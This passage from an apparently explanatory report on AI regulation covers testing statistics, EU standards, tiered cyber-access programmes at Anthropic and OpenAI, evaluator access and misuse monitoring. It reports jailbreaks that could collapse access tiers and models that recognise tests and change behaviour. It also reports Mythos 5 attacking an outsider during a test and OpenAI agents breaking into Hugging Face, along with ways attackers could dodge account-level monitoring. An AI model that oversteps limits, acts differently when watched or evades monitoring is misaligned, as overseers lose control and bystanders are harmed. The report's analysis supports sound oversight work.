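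Companies therefore study more common events, such as injury crashes. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had significantly fewer of these crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same cities. This result is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate.

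Showing that an AI system fails in a certain way less than once in ten million uses would take 30 million uses without such a failure. If one failure occurred, the tester would need about 47 million uses in total. At $3 each, the price given earlier for a document analysis by Fable 5, 30 million uses would cost $90 million. Reviewers who spent one minute on each output would need 500,000 hours. Software could do much of the reviewing, but the test would then be only as reliable as that software. The developer would also have to repeat the test after any change that might affect the failure rate.

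The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to one in 1,000 questions about combining medicines, and never fails otherwise. If only one test question in ten million is of this kind, a run of 30 million will include about three of them, and there is a 99.7% chance that none of them produces a failure. Suppose the model passes, and a pharmacy chain then adds it to a popular app without changing its weights. If such questions rise to 1% of all use, the model will fail once in 100,000 uses, 100 times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

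Driving has this problem too, since a car tested in sunny Phoenix may do badly in snow. Its operational design domain can exclude snow until the company has tested the car in those conditions. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its use, and some users search for inputs that make it fail. A jailbreak that random attempts would find only once in ten million tries can work nearly every time for someone who knows it.

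After release, evidence accumulates much faster. A service that handles 100 million requests a day receives 30 million requests from real users in about seven hours. This helps only if somebody notices the failures. Wrong answers are harder to notice than car crashes, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

### Which parts suit AI

The operating domain is probably the most useful idea to borrow. For the school tutor described earlier, a declaration might specify mathematics, pupils aged 11 to 14, no tools, and a teacher who can read the conversations. Testers could then sample questions from the right population, which makes the 3/p calculation more meaningful, and inspectors could compare the declaration with what the school actually does. Enforcing the domain would be harder than in a car, which can measure its own speed and position. Ordinary software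 can reliably deny the tutor access to email, but deciding whether a pupil's question is still about mathematics requires a classifier, which will make mistakes.

Change control suits AI too, although it would depend on contracts. An approval would have to specify the model version, instructions, tools and safeguards. The deployer would need notice before the host replaced the model, and enough time to test the replacement. The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it is hard to tell in advance which changes are substantial. In AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, one added section of instructions prevented most of the attacks. A change of the same size could also make a system more dangerous, and engineers cannot trace the effects of such a change as they could in a braking system.

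Aviation's incident reporting works partly because everyone knows who should report and to whom. AI companies have not settled this. NIST, the US government's standards institute, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 that more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. A confidential channel like NASA's could encourage engineers to report near misses that the law does not require companies to disclose.

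A hosted model is easier to recall than a car, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed, but a recall also shuts down everything built on the model. An airworthiness directive can give airlines a deadline to replace one part while they keep flying. An AI regulator would need similar powers to restrict one tool or one use without withdrawing the whole model.

A single design approval is the least suitable approach for AI. It works for an airliner because every airline uses the aircraft for much the same purpose, with trained crews. Kierans and colleagues note that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities, create risks during development, or be used in unpredictable ways. They cite work by Rismani and colleagues in which methods from aviation and medical devices revealed hazards in machine learning, but had to be combined with continuous monitoring after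 deployment.

### Certifying a system for one use

Many of these objections are weaker if the regulator certifies a system for one use rather than the underlying model. Aviation regulators already separate components from whole systems to some extent. An engine has its own type certificate, but the regulator still examines the aircraft built around it. A hospital could similarly seek approval for a tool that summarises patients' notes. The hospital knows who will use the tool and what records it will process, and could test it realistically on past cases, much as a bank tests a credit-scoring model on old loans.

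The AI Act takes roughly this approach to high-risk systems, which it defines largely by their intended purpose. For most of the uses it lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. In that respect, the Act is closer to the American system for cars than to the European one.

Certifying specific uses of AI leaves a lot out, however. Millions of people use a chatbot for whatever occurs to them, so it has no single use to certify. A small company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to produce the evidence, and hundreds of companies might each pay to discover the same fault. Criminals will not apply for a certificate. Kierans and colleagues add that although a system for assessing job candidates is risky because of how it is used, the model inside it may already be dangerous during training. Product certification is therefore better suited to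 preventing accidents in legitimate products than to preventing theft or deliberate misuse.

### AI standards at the end of 2026

Certification requires a standard. The best-known one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets it, and ISO/IEC (2025) published requirements for those auditors. The certificate applies to the organisation. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this with the AI Act's focus on the safety of individual systems. A company could hold the certificate and still sell an unsafe product.

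European standards are supposed to cover AI systems. Authorities presume that a provider meets the matching legal requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

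Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points to the scale of the work and to disputes among hundreds of experts about whether to prioritize speed or consensus. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that some drafts could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

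The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, took legal effect on 14 October. It covers a provider's quality management, such as documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 is closer to aviation's production certificate than to its type certificate, because it can support a finding that the provider works in an orderly way but cannot establish that a hiring system is accurate or secure.

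The standards that would cover the systems in more detail are unfinished. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, went out for consultation in May 2026, eight months after its planned date. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on keeping logs, followed later that month, more than fifteen months late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the missing standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

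Even when finished, the standards may not specify how safe an AI system must be. The draft risk management standard, summarised in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Aviation regulators chose and published a limit of one failure in a billion hours, whereas each AI provider would choose its own figure. This is reasonable because the standard has to cover many kinds of system, but two companies could meet it with very different levels of safety.

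The committees' choices carry legal weight, so how they work matters too. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complainant had raised questions about the committee's transparency rules and the range of experts on it.

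Europe has no standard against which general-purpose models can be certified. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested one. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

American work on AI standards is voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. In July, NIST also launched a service that uses unpublished data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unpublished questions make it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but a good grade is evidence only about the task tested. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites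 comments until February on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

None of this amounts to certification, although outside checks may become more common. Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026) cites a Reuters report that leading AI companies agreed at the White House in September to voluntary standards with independent audits.

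Voluntary standards can still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court ruled that it was negligent not to, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer liable for ignoring precautions that NIST recommends, such as having a plan to halt a dangerous system, even if its competitors ignored them too.

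## Deciding who gets which version of a model

A company that hosts its own AI model can offer it in several access tiers, each with its own safeguards and conditions, and decide who may use each tier. Aviation regulators similarly license pilots as well as aircraft.

Access tiers are most useful where honest and dishonest people make the same request, as they often do when looking for software vulnerabilities, because a developer that treats all users alike has to either help both groups or refuse both.

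Such tiers are a form of structured access, which Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022. In December 2024, Kembery and colleagues called for a research field, "model access governance", to work out which groups should get which kinds of access. They criticized earlier work for focusing on public access and relying mostly on theoretical risks. They also warned that too much access could let dangerous models spread irreversibly, while too little could prevent good uses, delay safety research and leave a few companies with too much power.

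Much of that call is now out of date. It urged developers to publish, within about a year, their criteria for widening, narrowing and refusing access, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published detailed rules for cybersecurity.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a six-person firm does penetration testing, which means trying to break into other companies' systems, with their permission, to test their defences. The public version of a model refuses to write the attack code the firm needs, so the firm applies for a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the application process in detail, and OpenAI has similar rules for its own scheme, Daybreak.

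An administrator applies from the account the organisation will use, because Anthropic's approval does not carry over to its other accounts. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. These checks make it hard to apply under an invented name, but they are less effective against a real company with a hidden owner, a problem that chip exporters also face. They also do not cover everything a government might want to know. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time when a US order made it necessary that June.

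The firm must then describe its work and prove that it does this work. One credential in its own name may be enough, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without one, it can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or redacted report from the past year. A criminal who once worked in the trade may meet more of these requirements than a talented newcomer.

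Reviewers will make some mistakes however strict they are. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them criminals, and reviewers turn away 90% of the criminals and 5% of the honest applicants. They would approve five criminals and reject about 500 honest applicants. Demanding more proof might keep out some of the remaining criminals, but it would also exclude more honest applicants.

If the firm qualifies only for a lower tier than it wanted, Anthropic gives it that tier while considering the rest of the application. On most business accounts, an administrator must then turn on the new access for particular staff. Once it is on, the classifiers let more hacking requests through. Anthropic warns that they will still block some legitimate work, and it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier. Its biology safeguards also stay in place, because skill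 in computer security doesn't show that someone can be trusted with dangerous pathogens.

Approved accounts are worth stealing, and having fewer of them lowers the chance that one is stolen. Anthropic limits its two higher tiers to 75 and 25 users. If each account has an independent 0.5% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one is taken over is about 31% for 75 accounts (1 − 0.995^75) and about 12% for 25. Organisations in these tiers also need phishing-resistant logins, devices they control, and background checks. Anthropic partly relies on their word for this, because they "attest" to these controls.

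Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that works for clients needs a second approval for each service it sells. Usually, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished results that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI likewise forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. Without such rules, one approved company could serve hundreds of people whom nobody has checked.

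A similar gap arises when customers reach a model through another company's platform. Anthropic requires these customers to link their cloud account to an account it has verified. Most Amazon Bedrock customers still could not join the programme in late 2026, because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated warnings, which Bedrock did not support.

Most participants must also let Anthropic keep records of their use. The company can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An unsuccessful applicant may try again after seven days, but the rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. Withdrawing access does not take back what the user has already obtained, so an attack program written by the model will still run after Anthropic closes the account.

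### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began with partners it chose itself. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave them a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that there were only about 40 of these partners. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* describes an expansion that added roughly 150 more, in 15 countries.

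For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters. But an attack on the electricity grid of a country with five million people would affect far fewer, however badly those people needed protection.

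When Anthropic announced the expansion, it still thought existing safeguards were too weak for a general release. On 9 June, having judged for itself that they had become good enough, it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to its Glasswing partners.

The current versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations apply for Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity or another for the life sciences. Because both tiers use the same model, Anthropic does not have to train two and can move a customer between tiers without changing the weights. The drawback is that only safeguards keep Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos, so a jailbreak that defeated all of them would remove the difference between the tiers.

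In August 2026 Anthropic added a way to benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model, and that the danger is much lower if they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Other security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way.

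Direct access widened in October, when the Cyber Verification Program went from one level to three.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
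| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

These published criteria are clearly better than a list of partners chosen in private, because applicants can at least see what evidence to collect. The top tier is more troubling for organisations outside the United States, because Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government" and applicants must explain which activities they cannot carry out in the tier below. A foreign central bank might hesitate to tell the US government how it plans to run test attacks on its own payment system.

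### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI aimed at a wider group from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and by May the scheme had three tiers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes them as the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small group of specialists.

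OpenAI illustrated the tiers with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user requested code to exploit the flaw, the ordinary model refused and offered harmless checks instead. The middle tier wrote the code, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the attack against a live address, the middle tier refused, and GPT-5.5-Cyber carried it out on a test service.

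In August OpenAI replaced these tiers with Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for break-in tests and research on attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with an internal set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, complied with 95.0%.

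Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests, so OpenAI trained a separate version that refuses less. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday defensive work because the test contains only advanced requests, such as getting past a login.

The more permissive model is not always better. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than it at finding and reporting flaws, and on the standard version of a hard test of writing exploits. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reports that the more permissive model beat OpenAI's other models at every task. A security team that needs thorough reports might be better off in the lower tier.

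By late November 2026, under the GPT-6 models, the effect of a tier also depended on the model.

| Model | Without approval | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
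| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender with Blue access alone therefore gets relaxed safeguards mainly on older models. As OpenAI releases newer ones, the same approval covers a smaller share of its models. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue.

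OpenAI had a reason to be stricter with GPT-6 Astra. In August it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on OpenAI's own risk scale. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write demonstration attacks. Daybreak organisations got Astra first, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) said that other paying customers would have it within days.

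Checking users does not stop a model from going too far by itself. Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during AISI's July test, even though the researchers running the test were honest. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts downloadable models. GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, is partly a response to such failures. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, would rather rely on the customer's network to contain an agent. An approved customer would be wise to have a network barrier, because it works even if the training fails.

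### Access for outside testers and researchers

Defenders mostly want a model that refuses less. Evaluators may also need to read a model's unedited reasoning, retrain it or examine its weights. The European code of practice for developers commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled what "sufficient" means.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, offer a common vocabulary. They use three levels of access that other researchers had proposed.

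| Level | What the evaluator can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The model's answers and basic documents | Basic checks and some weak points |
| Grey box | Also the probabilities behind each word, fine-tuning, and fuller documents | Better attempts to draw out hidden abilities |
| White box | Also the weights, training data and the developer's internal findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

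Evaluators increasingly need more than the first level. At a RUSI event in May, summarised in *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants worried about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. Such a model's answers may look good, but an evaluator who can read its unedited reasoning has a better chance of noticing this. AISI's researchers relied on unedited reasoning when they studied Mythos 5.

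Deeper access also gives thieves more to steal. To weigh access against security, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, governments and civil society. The resulting matrix gives each of seven risks a severity rating of low, medium or high for each type of access, from sending a model questions to using its computing infrastructure.

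The seven risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of it from technical know-how, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the project. Some arise even at the lowest level of access. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions could collect enough answers to train an imitation, so Hurel and colleagues reject the idea that black-box access is safe and white-box access dangerous.

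The closest real example cited is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody put the whole model on a public file-sharing network. In another, from August 2025, attackers used a customer-service chatbot's stolen access tokens to copy large amounts of business data. Few of the cases involve evaluators, and companies disclose little about such incidents, so the severity ratings are expert judgements that nobody can yet check against a record of how often evaluators cause leaks.

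RUSI's researchers recommend giving evaluators only the access a test needs, for a limited time, and planning as if somebody will eventually break in. They assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also want the industry to agree on names for access levels, adopt shared security standards, and revise the framework as threats change. If developers and evaluators agreed on such precautions in advance, a developer would find it harder to cite vague security concerns to turn down a tester it finds inconvenient.

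The matrix covers the dangers of granting access much more thoroughly than the dangers of refusing it. Google supported the project, although the researchers state that the views are their own, and Google's staff and competitors have an obvious interest in protecting trade secrets. The work also leaves out government testers such as AISI. Most importantly, a company that follows every recommendation still chooses who examines its model.

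### Whether defenders should get the strongest tools first

The case for giving defenders a powerful model some months early is that they can repair flaws that criminals would otherwise find with a similar one. A repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, however good the attacker's model later becomes. Withholding these models also hinders defenders. Many found that leading models often refused their requests in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Goller says Hugging Face's responders could not use such models while dealing with the break-in.

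Project Glasswing quickly showed that the model could find flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed over 90%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

Repairs have been much slower. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers at 1,596, of which they had fixed 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers had fixed 532 flaws in about five months. At that pace, clearing the rest would take well over three years, even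 with no new reports.

These figures are rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting many duplicates by November. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The count covers only open-source projects, not anything partners fixed in their own products, so it is better evidence about overworked volunteers than about large companies with security teams.

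VulnCheck, a security firm, was more critical, calculating five months into the project that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic agrees that the delay comes from people having to check each finding before reporting it. Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is ready. If maintainers cannot keep up, some details may become public while the software is still vulnerable, and the head start will have helped attackers too.

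The lead may be short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April, and by August OpenAI was preparing a model whose hacking ability worried it enough to delay the release. Four months is a useful lead for a bank that can update its own systems in a week, but far too short for a library that two volunteers maintain and thousands of other programs depend on. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits pay for using Claude, which can draft patches, but not directly for the people who have to check the patches.

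Another question is who should decide. Anthropic and OpenAI sell these models, so they have reasons to favour large customers, and they face little outside scrutiny when they reject an applicant. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large software company can demonstrate more easily than a town council. But the companies know their models best and can withdraw access within minutes, and few public bodies could have vetted applicants as quickly in 2026.

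Foreign organisations' access depends on the US government as well as the company. When Anthropic began to restore Mythos 5 after the June suspension, a group of US organisations got it back first. Foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government, although their systems were no less exposed.

Products such as Claude Security help small organisations find flaws and get repairs without passing the checks for direct access. But these organisations still depend on what the vendor chooses to offer, and a small country's security agency may want to investigate something that no product covers.

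Kembery and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider how to help people who lose access or never get it. One modest step would be a public body that hears appeals from rejected applicants, while companies handle the routine checks. The body would have to see the companies' reasons for refusing applicants, including intelligence about suspected criminals that the companies would prefer to keep secret.

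## Monitoring models in use and blocking misuse

A developer that vets applicants for a less restricted tier learns who they are, but not what they will do with that access. It knows even less about most users of its public models. Developers therefore also practise continuous monitoring, which means they collect evidence about a model and act on it for as long as people use the model.

Monitoring is partly a response to jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to them. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that each unlocks very little, or hard to find, and to use monitoring to shut down any that worked.

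### From a request to a decision

Providers of hosted models record every request and link it to an account. They count the input, output and reasoning tokens because they bill for them. The text itself is more sensitive, and providers keep it for different periods. Ansari found that, by default, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models that it hosts, such as Claude Fable.

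Classifiers then screen requests and answers. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, attack code, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can limit it to known, legitimate users |
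| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk category is the hardest to handle because a classifier has access only to the conversation and cannot verify who is asking or who authorized the request.

Users see a notice when the classifiers pass a request to a weaker model, but some of Fable 5's other safeguards were invisible at first. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards are harder to probe, so the company could aim them more narrowly and cause few false alarms. Within days of the launch, Anthropic called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. Users, including attackers looking for the limits of the safeguards, can now tell when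 they are getting a weaker answer.

Some flagged conversations go to human reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to Fable and Mythos, employees cannot normally read the conversations the company keeps. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The company can then slow, suspend or close the account.

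OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the law requires developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer's contract otherwise bars it from keeping data.

Engineers can use findings from reviewers and outside researchers to build new safeguards, for example by training a classifier to recognise a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a site where researchers disclose security flaws, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks.

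AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds this programme unusually open because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and are free to tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a researcher who finds a serious one may have nobody obvious to tell.

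### Fable 5's safety margin

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

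Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. If it blocks everything above 80, it stops 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 50, it stops 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The lower threshold lets through a tenth as many harmful requests but blocks 20 times as many harmless ones. These figures are invented, but any developer that lowers its threshold to catch more harmful requests faces this kind of trade-off.

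The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that Anthropic would have been fairly content to allow. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful task, and a "universal" one unlocks a range of them. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return on 30 June.

After a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier and added it to the restored version. The classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change was worth the disruption to programmers.

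Anthropic later relaxed several safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Most of the reduction was in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about life sciences research still went to other models.

The next version brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, but elsewhere in the announcement the same figure refers to interventions per session in Claude Code, which would include correct blocks. Part of the fall also came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them, and allowing a task reduces the number of interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

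### Finding 100 malicious conversations in 100 million

Monitoring has a statistical problem that better classifiers only partly solve. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model in a day, and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second filter checks the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the false alarms.

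| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Chance that a conversation is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Kept by the second filter | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

The first filter wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, but there are so many innocent conversations that nearly everything it flags is innocent. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing everything it flags would take about 16,700 hours. The second filter cuts this to about 180 hours, or one day's work for 23 people, but the two filters together miss about 14 malicious conversations.

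This calculation assumes that the second filter can catch the first one's mistakes. If both are language models reading the same text, they may misclassify the same conversations, and the second will then remove far fewer false alarms. The second filter helps more if it uses other evidence, such as the account's age or what the same user asked last week.

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does after each alarm. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch, far too many for people to review, but users usually just got an answer from a weaker model. If the company in the example automatically closed every account that the first filter flagged, it would punish about 1,000 innocent users for each guilty one.

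A company can identify misuse much more accurately by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and all the malicious conversations come from five of those accounts. The company reviews any account with at least three flagged conversations. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching three, so reviewers would see roughly six innocent accounts and, almost certainly, all five malicious ones. If the attackers disguised their work so that the filter caught only 30% of the malicious conversations, each of their accounts would still have a 96% chance of reaching three.

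In practice, though, false alarms are not spread randomly across users. A professional who tests companies' defences may set off the filter every day, and a few thousand such people would outnumber the attackers. An attacker could also open a new account for every conversation. But the example shows why a developer would want to keep conversations for a while, because it cannot link twenty requests if it deletes each one after answering.

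### Data retention against privacy

Before June 2026, many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic discarded requests and answers once it had processed them. With Fable 5, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days, hoping to spot espionage and extortion campaigns. It then deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

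Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that a business may also have to notify all its own customers and update contracts before another company can store their data.

On 19 August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, an alternative that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, and its staff cannot read even a flagged conversation unless the customer shares it. Customers must set up the storage themselves,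 and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

Anthropic soon followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It too lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer's staff.

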